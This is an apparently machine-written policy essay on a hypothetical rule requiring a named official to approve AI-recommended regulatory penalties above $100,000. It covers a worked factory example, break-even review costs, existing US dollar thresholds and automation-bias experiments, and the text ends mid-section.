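# Human approval for AI-recommended regulatory penalties above $100,000

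## How a penalty is set, and where AI and the approving official come in

A civil penalty is money that a regulator or court orders a person or company to pay for breaking a rule, without a criminal conviction. Tax authorities impose civil penalties for late returns, and environmental agencies impose them for unreported emissions. Penalties range from about the size of a parking fine to billions of dollars.

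Regulators now use artificial intelligence (AI) for some of the work that leads to these orders, mostly to detect people and companies that may have broken a rule. AI systems can also propose the penalty, and have begun to do so in at least one Chinese province. A rule could require a named official to approve any AI-recommended penalty above $100,000 before it takes effect. The recommendation is the system's proposed finding of violation and penalty amount, before any official has adopted it. The reviewer is the official whose approval the rule requires, and the approval threshold is $100,000.

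No known statute sets exactly this rule, so the $100,000 threshold is a hypothetical figure for study. Some existing laws partly resemble the rule, and researchers have run experiments on how people treat automated advice, so there is evidence to judge it by.

### From a missing report to a bill

In a hypothetical case, a factory must file regular emissions reports with an environmental agency. The agency's AI system compares the reports due with those received and flags 14 as missing. At this detection step, the agency only suspects a violation.

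The next step is the finding of violation, which is a legal conclusion. Someone has to establish that the duty existed, that it applied to this company and that the company failed to meet it. In this case, the evidence is a gap in the agency's own records.

The next step is to calculate the penalty. Penalty schemes commonly start from a base amount for the type of violation, multiply it by the number of violations, and adjust the product for the circumstances. The count can matter more than the base, because if a statute treats each day of delay as a separate violation, a form filed 100 days late counts as 100 violations. In the factory's case, the base is $10,000 per report and no adjustment is needed, so the system recommends 14 × $10,000 = $140,000.

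The recommendation is wrong because the factory's facility number had changed and three of the reports had arrived under the old one. The company missed 11 reports, so the correct penalty is $110,000. A reviewer who checks only the arithmetic will not find the error, because the multiplication is correct. To find it, the reviewer has to search the filing records under the old number or ask the company. Both amounts are above $100,000, so the rule requires approval either way.

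Penalties in real cases often depend on the adjustments, which lawyers call aggravating and mitigating factors. Shanghai's economy and information technology commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会) has officials weigh eight factors under its 2026 rules on discretion over penalties, *上海市经济和信息化领域行政处罚裁量权基准适用规定*: how long the violation lasted, how often it happened, how much the offender was at fault, whom or what it harmed, its means and scale, its consequences, whether the offender put things right, and whether the offender cooperated with inspectors. Regulators may put these in tables, with grades and a point score for each factor.

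American financial regulators seem to work within looser limits. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, and the Office of Foreign Assets Control, which enforces economic sanctions, do have penalty matrices. But the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Rationalizing Enforcement in the U.S. Financial System* (2026) describes agencies with "vast discretion" over the sanctions they impose, because statutes and policies constrain them little in practice. (The Committee gets some of its money from corporations and some of its members from finance, an industry with an interest in predictable penalties.) Wide discretion makes it much harder to measure how often an AI system's recommendations are wrong, because two competent officials can reach different sums. Where a table fixes the points, as in the factory's case, there is a right answer, and anyone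 can show that an amount is wrong.

After the calculation, the agency notifies the company, which normally gets a chance to reply before the decision becomes final. In August 2026, Jiangsu, a province on China's east coast, issued rules that can shorten this stage in simple market-regulation cases. According to 交汇点's *全国首发！江苏出台市场监管“简案快办”省级规范性文件* (2026), a provincial news report, a company ordinarily has five days to state its case, but officials can issue the decision at once if the company accepts the facts, the law and the proposed outcome, and waives its reply in writing. Jiangsu limits this fast track to cases with clear facts and no dispute, and a company that changes its mind goes back to the ordinary procedure.

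A company that disagrees with a final decision can usually appeal, within the agency or to a court. So the factory has two more chances to avoid the extra $30,000, but only if someone at the company notices that the agency's list includes three reports the company did file. An appeal also takes time and may require a lawyer, and a company that expects to spend more than $30,000 on it has a reason to pay the extra amount instead. Appeals therefore can't be relied on to correct errors the reviewer misses.

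### What AI does at regulators now

The term "AI" covers software used at quite different points in this process. Most of the tools regulators use today are for targeting, which means choosing whom to examine. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, gave two American examples: the Securities and Exchange Commission uses machine learning to identify suspicious filings and insider trading, and the Environmental Protection Agency has experimented with automating the choice of facilities to inspect. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority has built AI agents that go through online purchases as a shopper would, looking for practices such as drip pricing, in which a seller adds mandatory fees late in the checkout. According to the DRCF (2026), a forum of four British regulators, this work enabled the authority to open investigations into eight businesses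 and send advisory letters to a hundred more. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), another member, tried language models on websites that make it hard for customers to cancel or complain. The models were fast but misread some pages, and the FCA concluded that human review remained essential.

A targeting tool produces a lead, and officials still have to build the case, though they may not examine the lead critically. In Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, a language model checks tender documents for unlawful conditions and signs of collusion. In one sewer project, it found 456 matching passages, 101 identical images and 44 shared typos in two supposedly independent bids. Xinhua's *Across China* (2026) reported that experts unanimously adopted the system's findings in 91.17% of the 657 cases they reviewed. This rate could reflect a very accurate system or strong automation bias, the tendency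 to follow automated advice instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. Xinhua did not report what the experts did when the system was wrong, which is needed to distinguish between these explanations.

A rule-based penalty calculator applies a fixed formula to the number of violations and the factor scores that someone has entered. The software can be very simple, and the US Internal Revenue Service has long issued some tax penalties by computer. The same inputs always give the same amount, and anyone with the formula can redo the calculation by hand. But the result depends on the inputs being right. If someone enters 14 violations for the factory, the calculator returns $140,000 even if that count is wrong.

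Language models that draft findings are newer, and their mistakes are harder to locate. SRIBD's *Enforcement Model*, a project of the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data, uses a model trained on past enforcement records to write administrative enforcement documents. China Daily (2025) reported that a local government's AI assistants in Shenzhen could instantly produce first drafts of such documents. Such a draft may present the facts, the legal reasoning and the penalty amount in fluent official prose, and any of these may be wrong.

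Few published examples show AI proposing the penalty itself. The clearest from 2025 and 2026 is again Jiangsu. MLex's *China's Jiangsu market regulator uses AI in investigations, penalty decisions* (2026) reports that the provincial market regulator uses AI to help officials investigate cases, find gaps in the evidence and recommend penalties. A local news report, 紫牛新闻's *视频｜感受监管 “智” 变 江苏省市场监管局举行“人工智能+”路演* (2026), lists the functions as guidance through the case, help with discretion over the penalty, drafting and statistics. "Help with discretion" could mean proposing a sum, suggesting a range or pointing to the right row of a table.

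According to the same report, the regulator wants the system because of its caseload. Jiangsu's market regulators have 4,843 enforcement staff, who handle more than 360,000 complaints and reports and more than 60,000 penalty cases a year. That is about 74 complaints and reports and 12 penalty cases per person. Officials with that caseload have good reason to welcome a penalty the system has already worked out, but they have little time to check it.

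The FCA's publicly stated plans are more modest. In June 2026 its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, spoke of AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster Than The Law* (2026). By October he was describing agents that could review cases, gather intelligence and flag gaps for staff. EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026) noted that his draft speech gave no timetable and left judgments about AI-driven market manipulation to human specialists.

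Two Chinese benchmarks bear on whether current models could do the whole job, from the evidence to a defensible sum. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026) covers environmental enforcement, and one of its tasks is to decide whether a case calls for a penalty, a lighter penalty or none. The task focuses on borderline cases, such as a minor violation that the company quickly corrected or a case where responsibility is unclear. *ChJGBench* (2026) tests models on writing court judgments. On its criminal cases, eight of the nine models scored between 0.96 and 0.98 for the charge but only between 0.48 and 0.61 for the fine.

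These were criminal fines in Chinese courts, where judges have discretion over the amount, so a low score need not mean an indefensible sum. Stronger models have since overtaken GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among those tested. Still, the gap is wide and appears in model after model. A system can be nearly always right about which rule someone broke but much less reliable about the size of the penalty, so a reviewer who has confirmed the violation has learned little about whether the amount is right.

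Some legal scholars expect AI's share of this work to grow considerably. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, foresees AI agents as "producers and enforcers of law". O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, propose that regulators automate part of their own work. A company's AI system could then, for example, request guidance from a regulator's system and get an answer almost immediately. They add that many governance tasks should remain exclusively human. They do not list those tasks, but the decision to impose a large penalty is an obvious candidate.

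### What American agencies have been told

The closest thing to official American guidance is *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (Recommendation 2024-5), issued in 2024 by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure but cannot bind them. ACUS asks agencies considering an algorithmic tool to weigh, among other things, whether and how far it will "devolve decisional authority to automated systems". The worry is that a system that is officially only advisory will make the decisions in practice.

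ACUS recommends that anyone who relies on a tool's output to make enforcement decisions should have adequate training in the tool's capabilities, risks and limits, and should know how to assess the output before relying on it. It also recommends that when an agency informs a company of an action during an investigation, inspection, audit or prosecution, the agency should specify whether an algorithmic tool provided "a meaningful basis" for that action. Such a notice would help the factory, because knowing that a machine matched its reports by facility number would give it a better idea of where to look for the mistake.

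ACUS's Recommendation does not go as far as the rule under study, because it has no dollar threshold and does not require a named official to approve a penalty. The tasks it mentions are monitoring, detecting violations, choosing whom to investigate and gathering evidence, but not calculating penalties. That was a fair picture of what the tools did in late 2024. The White House has since issued new instructions on federal use of AI, but Kazia Nowacki, ACUS's deputy research director, argued in The Regulatory Review's *The Perils and Promise of AI in Regulatory Enforcement* that the Recommendation still helps agencies stay within their mandates.

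Karanicolas, whose report ACUS commissioned for the Recommendation, was more sceptical about human involvement. He called inserting a "human in the loop" unsatisfactory, because human review of automated decisions "is not always meaningful". He also observed that regulation through risk assessment deals better with structural harms than with harms to individuals. A wrong penalty harms an individual, and an agency can assess its system carefully, find it accurate on the whole, and still wrongly fine the factory $140,000.

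### What counts as approval

Karanicolas's complaint needs more precise terms, because "approval" covers very different acts. Nominal approval is a sign-off without any examination that could have changed the result. Substantive approval is a sign-off by someone who had the evidence, competence, time and authority to refuse, and who used them in reaching the decision.

Suppose a reviewer opens the factory's file, sees 14 missing reports at $10,000 each, confirms that the total is $140,000 and signs. That approval is nominal, even if the reviewer is sincere. A second reviewer searches the filings by company name as well as by facility number, finds the three reports and cuts the penalty to $110,000. This is an override, a reviewer's decision to reject or change a recommendation. Approval can also be substantive without an override. If the same search had found nothing, the second reviewer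 would have signed for $140,000, and the signature would have looked the same as the first reviewer's.

We can learn little from one signature, so this example covers a year of them, using illustrative figures throughout. Suppose an agency's AI system makes 1,000 recommendations a year for penalties above $100,000. Each review takes ten hours and costs $1,000, so the agency spends 10,000 hours and $1 million a year on review.

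Three rates describe what spending on review achieves. The recommendation error rate, *e*, is the share of recommendations that are wrong. If the system makes 1,000 recommendations a year and *e* is 5%, 50 are wrong and 950 are sound. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct. At 40%, they correct 20 of the 50 and let 30 through. The false-override rate, *f*, is the share of sound recommendations that reviewers wrongly reject or change. At 1%, they wrongly reject or change nine or ten of the 950 sound ones.

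The agency therefore ends the year with about 40 wrong outcomes, instead of the 50 it would have had without review. If its reviewers signed off on all 1,000 cases without really checking them, *d* and *f* would both be zero and all 50 errors would stand. Whether ten fewer wrong outcomes justify $1 million depends on how much money each error involves, and therefore on the penalty threshold the agency sets for review.

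## Why the line is a sum of money, and where to draw it

Human approval of penalties has several possible benefits, and only some of them depend on the size of the penalty. The most obvious benefit is avoiding an expensive mistake. The factory would overpay by $30,000 on its $140,000 bill, and a proportional error on a $2 million bill would cost a company about $430,000.

Approval also makes a person answerable for the decision to the company, the courts and the public. In its AI guidance for regulators, New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation places accountability with the organisation and the legally authorised decision-maker. It wants human involvement most at "points of consequence", which include enforcement action. The guidance sets no minimum sum, so by its standard someone should answer for a $2,000 penalty too. Accountability is therefore a good reason to require human approval, but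 it does little to justify a threshold of $100,000.

An official can also consider facts that the system never received or gave too little weight. For example, a factory may have lost its records in a flood, or its manager may have reported the gap before the agency noticed it. The official then has to decide how much to reduce the penalty, and this can change the amount a great deal where officials have wide discretion. Mitigating facts also arise in $5,000 cases, where people are least able to afford a lawyer to point them out.

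A threshold is necessary because reviewers have limited time. Jiangsu has about 12 penalty cases a year for each member of its enforcement staff, so a ten-hour review of every case would take each of them about three working weeks a year, on top of their other work.

A dollar threshold directs reviewers' hours to the cases where mistakes cost the most. Checking whether 14 reports arrived takes about as long when the penalty is $1,000 per report as when it is $10,000, but a mistake costs ten times as much at the higher rate. A dollar threshold is also easier to apply than a standard such as "serious", which people can argue about for weeks.

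### The balancing test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

American constitutional law has a standard form for this kind of argument. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the government could stop a worker's disability benefits before giving him an evidentiary hearing. Officials had concluded, mainly from written medical evidence, that Eldridge was no longer disabled. He could get a hearing afterwards, but a final decision would come more than a year after the payments stopped.

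The Court weighed three factors. The first is the private interest at stake. The second is the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of an additional safeguard. The third is the government's interest, including the money and staff time the safeguard would require. For the rule under study, the private interest is the penalty, the safeguard is the official's approval, and the government's burden is the work of review and its expense.

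The Court ruled against Eldridge. It reasoned that most benefit decisions rest on routine reports by doctors, so a hearing would add little accuracy, and that a worker who eventually won would receive full back pay. It judged the risk of error "as applied to the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". It also accepted that the cost of a safeguard may at some point outweigh its benefit, since money spent on procedure may leave less for the people the programme is meant to help.

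Justice Brennan wrote in his dissent that Eldridge's home was foreclosed on, his furniture was repossessed, and he, his wife and their children slept in one bed. A monetary threshold is a rule based on averages, so it allows some outcomes like this one.

*Mathews* does not require a second official to approve a penalty. It concerned a hearing in which the citizen takes part, whereas approval can happen entirely inside the agency. The majority also warned that "bare statistics" rarely measure fairness well and that financial cost alone does not determine which procedures are required. The case lists the factors to weigh, but an agency still has to assign numbers to them.

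### The break-even penalty

Suppose the AI system recommends a penalty of *P* dollars. Without review, wrong recommendations cost *eP* on average, where *e* is the recommendation error rate. A reviewer who corrects a share *d* of the wrong ones reduces that cost by *edP*. The same reviewer also spoils a share *f* of the sound ones, which adds a cost of (1 − *e*)*fP*. The review itself costs *c*. The average gain from reviewing one recommendation is therefore:

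gain = [*e·d* − (1 − *e*)*·f*] × *P* − *c*

The expression in square brackets is the share of the penalty's value that review saves. If we call it *n*, review pays for itself when *nP* is greater than *c*, which is to say when:

*P* > *c* / *n*, where *n* = *e·d* − (1 − *e*)*·f*

With the illustrative agency's figures, *n* is 0.05 × 0.40 − 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0105, so review saves about one cent per dollar of penalty. At $1,000 per review, the break-even penalty is $1,000 / 0.0105, or about $95,000.

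On these numbers, $100,000 is only just a sensible place for the line. If all 1,000 recommendations were for exactly $100,000, corrections would save $2 million, false overrides would cost $950,000 and reviews would cost $1 million, leaving the agency $50,000 ahead on $100 million of penalties. As the table shows, small changes in the rates overturn this result. All the table's figures are illustrative, and each later row changes one number from the first.

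| Change | *n* | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None (*e* = 5%, *d* = 40%, *f* = 1%, *c* = $1,000) | 0.0105 | about $95,000 |
| Catch rate falls to 20% | 0.0005 | $2 million |
| Catch rate falls to 15% | −0.0020 | none: review does harm at any amount |
| Error rate rises to 10% | 0.0310 | about $32,000 |
| Error rate falls to 2% | −0.0018 | none: review does harm at any amount |
| No false overrides | 0.0200 | $50,000 |
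| False-override rate rises to 2% | 0.0010 | $1 million |
| Each review costs $2,000 | 0.0105 | about $190,000 |

The catch rate has the largest effect. At a threshold of $100,000, reviewers need to catch at least 39% of the wrong recommendations for the smallest reviewed penalties to be worth reviewing. At 19%, their corrections and false overrides cancel out. Below 19%, the agency is paying for reviews that make its decisions worse, and raising the threshold can't help because the damage grows with the size of the penalty.

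The rows for the error rate are less intuitive. As the AI system gets better, reviewers have fewer mistakes to find and more sound recommendations to spoil. If *d* and *f* stay the same, review does more harm than good once the error rate falls below about 2.4%. An agency that upgrades its system would therefore have to measure all three rates again rather than keep its old threshold.

Even *e* is hard to estimate. In *Mathews*, the parties offered reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6% for the same benefits programme, depending on which decisions they counted. The Supreme Court put the overall rate at 12.2% of all benefit denials, or 3.3% excluding reversals at an early stage of reconsideration. With the illustrative *d*, *f* and *c*, the formula gives a break-even penalty of about $25,000 at the 12.2% rate and $283,000 at the 3.3% rate. Reversal rates also leave out errors that nobody contested,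 such as when a company pays a wrong penalty without complaint.

### What the formula assumes

The formula counts both kinds of error at the full value of the penalty, as if every wrong recommendation targeted a company that owed nothing and every false override cancelled a fully deserved penalty. But the factory did owe $110,000, so the error in its case was about 21% of the recommended sum. If both kinds of error typically cost 21% of the penalty, *n* shrinks in proportion and the break-even penalty rises from $95,000 to about $444,000. If wrong recommendations are off by 21% but false overrides cancel whole penalties, *n* is negative and the agency should not review recommendations at all.

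A wrongful penalty can also do more harm than its dollar amount. A company that pays $140,000 it doesn't owe may lose a loan or a contract as a result, or lay someone off. If each dollar wrongly taken does two dollars' worth of harm, and a false override still costs only the penalty, the break-even point falls to about $33,000. Whether to count the harm this way is partly a moral choice. Someone who thinks it much worse to punish the innocent than to let off the guilty will want a lower threshold than the formula gives. An economist might argue for a higher one because a penalty is a transfer, so the public gains most of what the company loses.

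The formula also uses the same rates for penalties of every size. Large cases probably involve more facts and more law, which would raise both *e* and the time each review takes. Reviewers may also pay more attention to penalties of $1 million or more. These effects work against each other, and an agency could find out which is stronger only by measuring the rates separately for small and large cases.

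Finally, the formula treats each error as independent, but software errors tend to come in groups. The system that missed the factory's three reports because of a changed facility number will also miss reports from any other company whose number changed. A reviewer who finds the cause can have the agency correct all those cases at once, including many below the threshold. This makes review worth more than *n* indicates, as long as the agency follows up on each override.

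### Dollar lines in existing law

Congress and federal agencies have set many dollar thresholds, with quite different consequences, and one of them is exactly $100,000. Under the U.S. Code's *Collection and compromise*, the head of a federal agency may compromise a claim, meaning settle it for less than the full amount, if the claim is for no more than $100,000 or a higher sum that the Attorney General sets. Above that limit, the agency needs the Justice Department's approval to accept a compromise, but it can reject an offer on its own, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards for the Compromise of Claims* (2000). These standards apply to statutory penalties as well as ordinary debts.

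This threshold therefore protects the Treasury from officials who are too lenient. An agency may demand full payment of a $5 million debt without asking anyone, but it needs permission to accept $4 million instead. The rule under study addresses the opposite problem. It holds large penalties until a person approves them, and does nothing about penalties that are too small. Both rules use $100,000, but that isn't evidence that the figure suits both purposes.

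The most similar rule comes from workplace safety. *Processing Significant and Novel Enforcement Cases* (2022), from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), sets out how the agency's San Francisco region was to handle its biggest cases. For penalties between $250,000 and $300,000, the region only had to notify the National Office by email. Above $300,000, the National Office had to approve the proposed citations before the region could issue them. Cases of $1 million or more with at least one wilful violation went through extra screening.

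OSHA's proposals came from human inspectors. The area director had to go through the file and sign a checklist, then a regional office tested the evidence as "devil's advocate", and the agency's lawyers had to concur. The schedule allowed nine weeks for all this, before a six-month legal deadline for issuing citations. Review on that scale surely costs far more than $1,000, which is a reason to set the line well above $100,000. Reviewers also need a lower catch rate when the line is higher. With the illustrative figures, they need to catch about 26% at a threshold of $300,000, compared with 39% at $100,000.

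Aviation law has the strictest lines, because only a federal district court can hear a case when the amount in dispute exceeds them. Since 2024, the U.S. Code has let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) impose a civil penalty of up to $1.2 million on a larger company and up to $100,000 on an individual. The FAA's *Enforcement Actions* page gives the same ceilings. The earlier ceilings were $400,000 for larger companies and $50,000 for individuals and small businesses. The new provision gives no figure for small businesses.

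The $100,000 threshold has precedents, but they differ on where to draw the line and whom it should protect. Some regulators reject a monetary line altogether. The US Treasury, for example, declined to add a dollar threshold to its rules on supervisors' approval of tax penalties.

### Splitting a penalty to stay under the line

An official who wants to avoid review can divide one penalty of $240,000 into three of $80,000. An AI system that opens a new case for each month of missing reports will split the penalty in the same way, even if nobody intends to avoid review.

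A court dealt with a similar problem in a dispute over skydiving. The FAA's *In the Matter of Pacific International Skydiving Center, Ltd* (2020) closed a case against a small Honolulu company that had allegedly dropped parachutists into or through clouds. The FAA sent one notice proposing $22,000 for two flights and later another proposing $33,000 for six more, both below the $50,000 ceiling for small businesses. The agency then combined them in one complaint for $55,000 and had its own administrative law judge hear the case.

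The federal appeals court held that the FAA had no power to do so. The ceiling applied to the total at stake in the single proceeding, which exceeded it. It made no difference that the judge had found violations on only three of the eight flights and imposed $4,125, or that the FAA's head had then raised this to $16,500. The court also reasoned that if only the first notice counted, the FAA could open a case with 49 violations at $1,000 each, a total of $49,000, and later ask for $10,000 each, or $490,000, without leaving its own tribunal.

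The approval rule could follow this decision by applying the threshold both to the largest sum proposed at any stage and to the total for the whole proceeding. An officer then couldn't avoid review by cutting a $140,000 recommendation to $99,000, and an increase from $90,000 to $150,000 would require review. The court expressly left open what should happen when an agency keeps the cases separate from beginning to end, as an official determined to avoid review would do. A rule on AI recommendations could cover such cases by adding up all penalties against the same company over, say, 12 months.

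Even without splitting, penalties may collect just below the line, which economists call bunching. An agency could look for it by comparing the number of penalties between $90,000 and $100,000 with the number between $100,000 and $110,000. It would need the same figures from before the rule, because some bunching has nothing to do with it. *2026 OSHA Civil Penalties Update* (Gilmore, 2026) gives the maximum for a serious violation as $16,550. Six of those come to $99,300, so OSHA would already have a cluster of penalties just below a $100,000 threshold.

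### Inflation, small penalties and small companies

If inflation raises the maximum by little more than 0.7%, those six violations will come to over $100,000 and need approval, though nothing about the case has changed.

Federal law normally raises civil penalties every year in line with consumer prices. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, White House budget director Vought (2026) told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts for 2026, because a government shutdown had prevented statisticians from producing the October 2025 price index and the statute allows no substitute. The annual adjustment covers only fixed penalties and statutory maximums, so an approval threshold would stay at $100,000 as penalties rose, unless its drafters provided for adjusting it too.

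Legislators can be slow to adjust a dollar limit for inflation themselves. Congress set the FAA's line at $50,000 in 1987 and left it there for individuals until 2024. Prices more than doubled in those 37 years, so even the new $100,000 line is lower in real terms than the original. The $100,000 limit on compromising claims dates from 1990, when Congress raised it from $20,000. The natural index for the approval rule would be reviewers' pay, because the break-even penalty is *c* / *n* and most of *c* is salary.

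A fixed line also misses penalties that are small individually but large in total. Suppose the illustrative agency's system recommends 5,000 penalties of $2,000 each, worth $10 million together, and none needs approval. At an error rate of 5%, 250 of them are wrong and cost people and companies $500,000. Reviewing all 5,000 would cost $5 million and, with *n* at 0.0105, save about $105,000. Under the formula, the agency is right not to review every case, but if it did nothing else, it would leave 250 errors uncorrected.

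A fixed threshold also doesn't adjust for a company's size. For a hypothetical shop with $600,000 in annual sales, a $90,000 penalty is 15% of sales, yet it takes effect without human approval. A $110,000 penalty against a hypothetical bank with $10 billion in revenue requires approval, though it is only about 0.001% of revenue. The Supreme Court considered hardship in *Mathews* when it distinguished disabled workers from welfare recipients, who could lose "the very means by which to live" while they waited for a decision.

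Discounts for small companies can make this problem worse. Gilmore lists a maximum of $165,514 for one wilful violation and mentions an 80% reduction on serious wilful violations for employers with up to 20 workers, which would bring the maximum down to about $33,000. That is below the $100,000 line, so the small employer pays less but loses the human review, even though $33,000 may hurt it more than $165,514 hurts a large manufacturer.

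Another gap is that the threshold depends on the sum the system recommends, which may be wrong. If the system had counted nine missing reports instead of 14, the factory's penalty would have been $90,000 and no reviewer would have seen the file. Reviewing only large recommendations can catch penalties that are too high, but it will seldom catch one that is far too low.

### Other triggers for review

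A regulator worried that the same penalty hurts a shop more than a bank could require approval above $100,000 or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. The shop would then get a review for any penalty over $6,000. But the regulator would need to know each company's turnover, which private firms may not publish, and would have many more cases to review. At the illustrative rates, reviewing a $6,000 penalty saves $63 and costs $1,000. The regulator would have to defend such reviews on grounds of hardship, by counting a dollar taken from a shop as far more harmful than a dollar taken from a bank.

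For the 5,000 small penalties, a limit on the total per batch makes more sense. An official would approve the whole $10 million before any of it took effect. Instead of checking individual files, the official would check which records the system compared, how it matched them and what it did when a number had changed. One reviewer could spend 100 hours on this, at a cost of $10,000, and a single correction might fix dozens of penalties.

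Regulators already use novelty as a trigger. Under OSHA's 2022 instructions, cases went to the National Office regardless of the penalty if they raised controversial or sensitive issues, or if they applied the law's general duty clause to certain hazards without a specific standard, such as workplace violence. In a memo on whistleblower cases, the U.S. Department of Labor (2023) combined monetary criteria, such as damages over $250,000, with others, such as a respondent with two earlier adverse findings in three years or a statute less than five years old.

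There is a good case for applying such a trigger to AI, because a model trained on past enforcement has few relevant examples when the statute is new, and its error rate is probably higher there. At an error rate of 10%, the illustrative break-even penalty is $32,000, so a flat $100,000 line would miss many unfamiliar cases that deserve review. The difficulty is deciding what counts as novel, since an official who wants to avoid the extra work can always call a case routine.

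The system could also refer cases to a reviewer when its confidence is low. This takes little effort, and it would be useful if the system's confidence matched its accuracy. But the factory's case would not have been referred, because nothing in the system's data cast doubt on its count. Uncertainty scores can identify blurred scans and borderline facts, but they help much less when the data is clear and measures the wrong thing. They should therefore be used only to add cases for review, never to remove them.

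Randomly reviewing penalties below the threshold can catch some of the errors the other triggers miss. If reviewers examined 100 of the 5,000 small penalties, at a cost of $100,000, the sample would contain about five wrong ones. If they caught wrong penalties 40% of the time, they would have about an 87% chance of catching at least one. Officials who split penalties would also know that any of the pieces might be reviewed. A fixed sum with aggregation, a novelty trigger and a random sample seems a better rule than the fixed sum alone, and requires only a modest number of extra reviews.

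The sample would also give the agency an estimate of *e*, but reviewers' mistakes would distort it. Reviewers would find two of the five wrong penalties and probably reject one sound penalty. The agency would then count three errors in 100 and estimate its error rate at 3% instead of the true 5%. Using 3% in the formula, it would raise the threshold from about $95,000 to about $435,000 and stop reviewing most of the cases in between, even though the errors its reviewers missed justified reviewing them.

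## How reviewers come to defer to automated advice

The 40% catch rate in these calculations is illustrative. Psychologists have measured actual catch rates since the 1990s by giving people automated advice that is sometimes wrong, first in simulated cockpits and later with medical scans and language models. In the medical experiments below, people reached the right answer in 20% to 67% of the cases where the advice was wrong.

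### Commission and omission errors

People make a commission error when they act on automated advice that is wrong, as an official would by approving a $140,000 penalty for the factory because the system wrongly counted 14 missing reports. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, if the factory's manager had written to the agency about a flood and the system's summary left the letter out, an official who read only the summary would not consider reducing the penalty.

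Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, looked for these errors in a simulated flight task. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students each flew eight short flights. They steered and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half also had an automated monitor that announced these events and told them how to respond. Of 100 events, the monitor missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew the monitor could be wrong and the gauges and map were always right.

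Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Even so, the students with the monitor did better overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others, because the monitor helped on the 88 events where it was right. An agency that looked only at the total would miss the errors the monitor introduced, which people working alone hardly ever made.

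### When it is reasonable to rely on the system

Reviewers can follow advice that is usually right without being biased. Suppose, for illustration, that a system judges 95% of violations correctly, an official working from the same file judges 90% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The system will be right and the official wrong in 9.5% of cases, while the official will be right and the system wrong in 4.5%. When they disagree, the system is therefore right about two times in three, so an official with no further evidence should usually accept its answer.

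The students in the flight experiment had no such justification. They could look at gauges they knew were accurate, so their errors do show automation bias. In the factory case, the reviewer can check the filing records in the same way, and one who accepts the count of 14 without searching them is making the same mistake as the students.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions can't prevent it. A second experiment in Skitka's report suggests that training can at least reduce it. Students who learned about both types of error followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. But telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant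 difference, and none of the training reduced omission errors.

### How a reviewer stops checking

A reviewer who opens the factory's file sees a recommended penalty of $140,000 that would take hours to check properly. The reviewer takes a shortcut and reads the file to see whether that figure looks reasonable, instead of working out what the company owes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes people's preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias.

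The reviewer's attention then moves to other work. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitor automation less closely when they also have other tasks to attend to. This can be a sensible use of limited time, but it doesn't always improve the other work. In the flight experiment, students with the monitor steered no better than students without it.

Even if the reviewer reconsiders the amount, the proposed figure still influences the decision. People start from a number they have seen and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested this on medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, where 25% was an important threshold. In 560 estimates made with AI advice, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in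 38. Similarly, an official deciding how much to reduce a penalty for cooperation might start from a proposed $140,000 and settle on $120,000, when they would have chosen $90,000 without seeing a figure first.

Trust also grows with every recommendation that seems right. The illustrative agency spends 10,000 hours a year on 1,000 reviews, enough work for about six people, who each see about 167 files. About eight of those files contain a wrong recommendation. At a 40% catch rate, the reviewer finds three of the eight and usually never learns about the other five. The reviewer also wrongly overrides one or two sound recommendations, so the system seems to be right about 97% of the time, when it is actually right 95% of the time. A reviewer who checks less carefully finds fewer errors, which makes the system seem more accurate and checking seem less necessary.

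General scepticism isn't enough to prevent this. The students in the flight experiment thought the monitor's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones.

Finally, a reviewer may feel that the system shares responsibility for the decision. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the monitor had taken over some of their responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44, where 1 is perfect) and more commission errors (0.66). The experiment had only 39 students, who filled in the questionnaire afterwards, so it is hard to say whether the feeling caused the errors. Adding a second person did not help in the second experiment, where 48 pairs made about as many errors as 48 students working alone. If an agency requires two signatures, each official may rely on the other.

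### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medicine has produced most of the recent experiments, partly because researchers can often establish the right answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to standard categories, using suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

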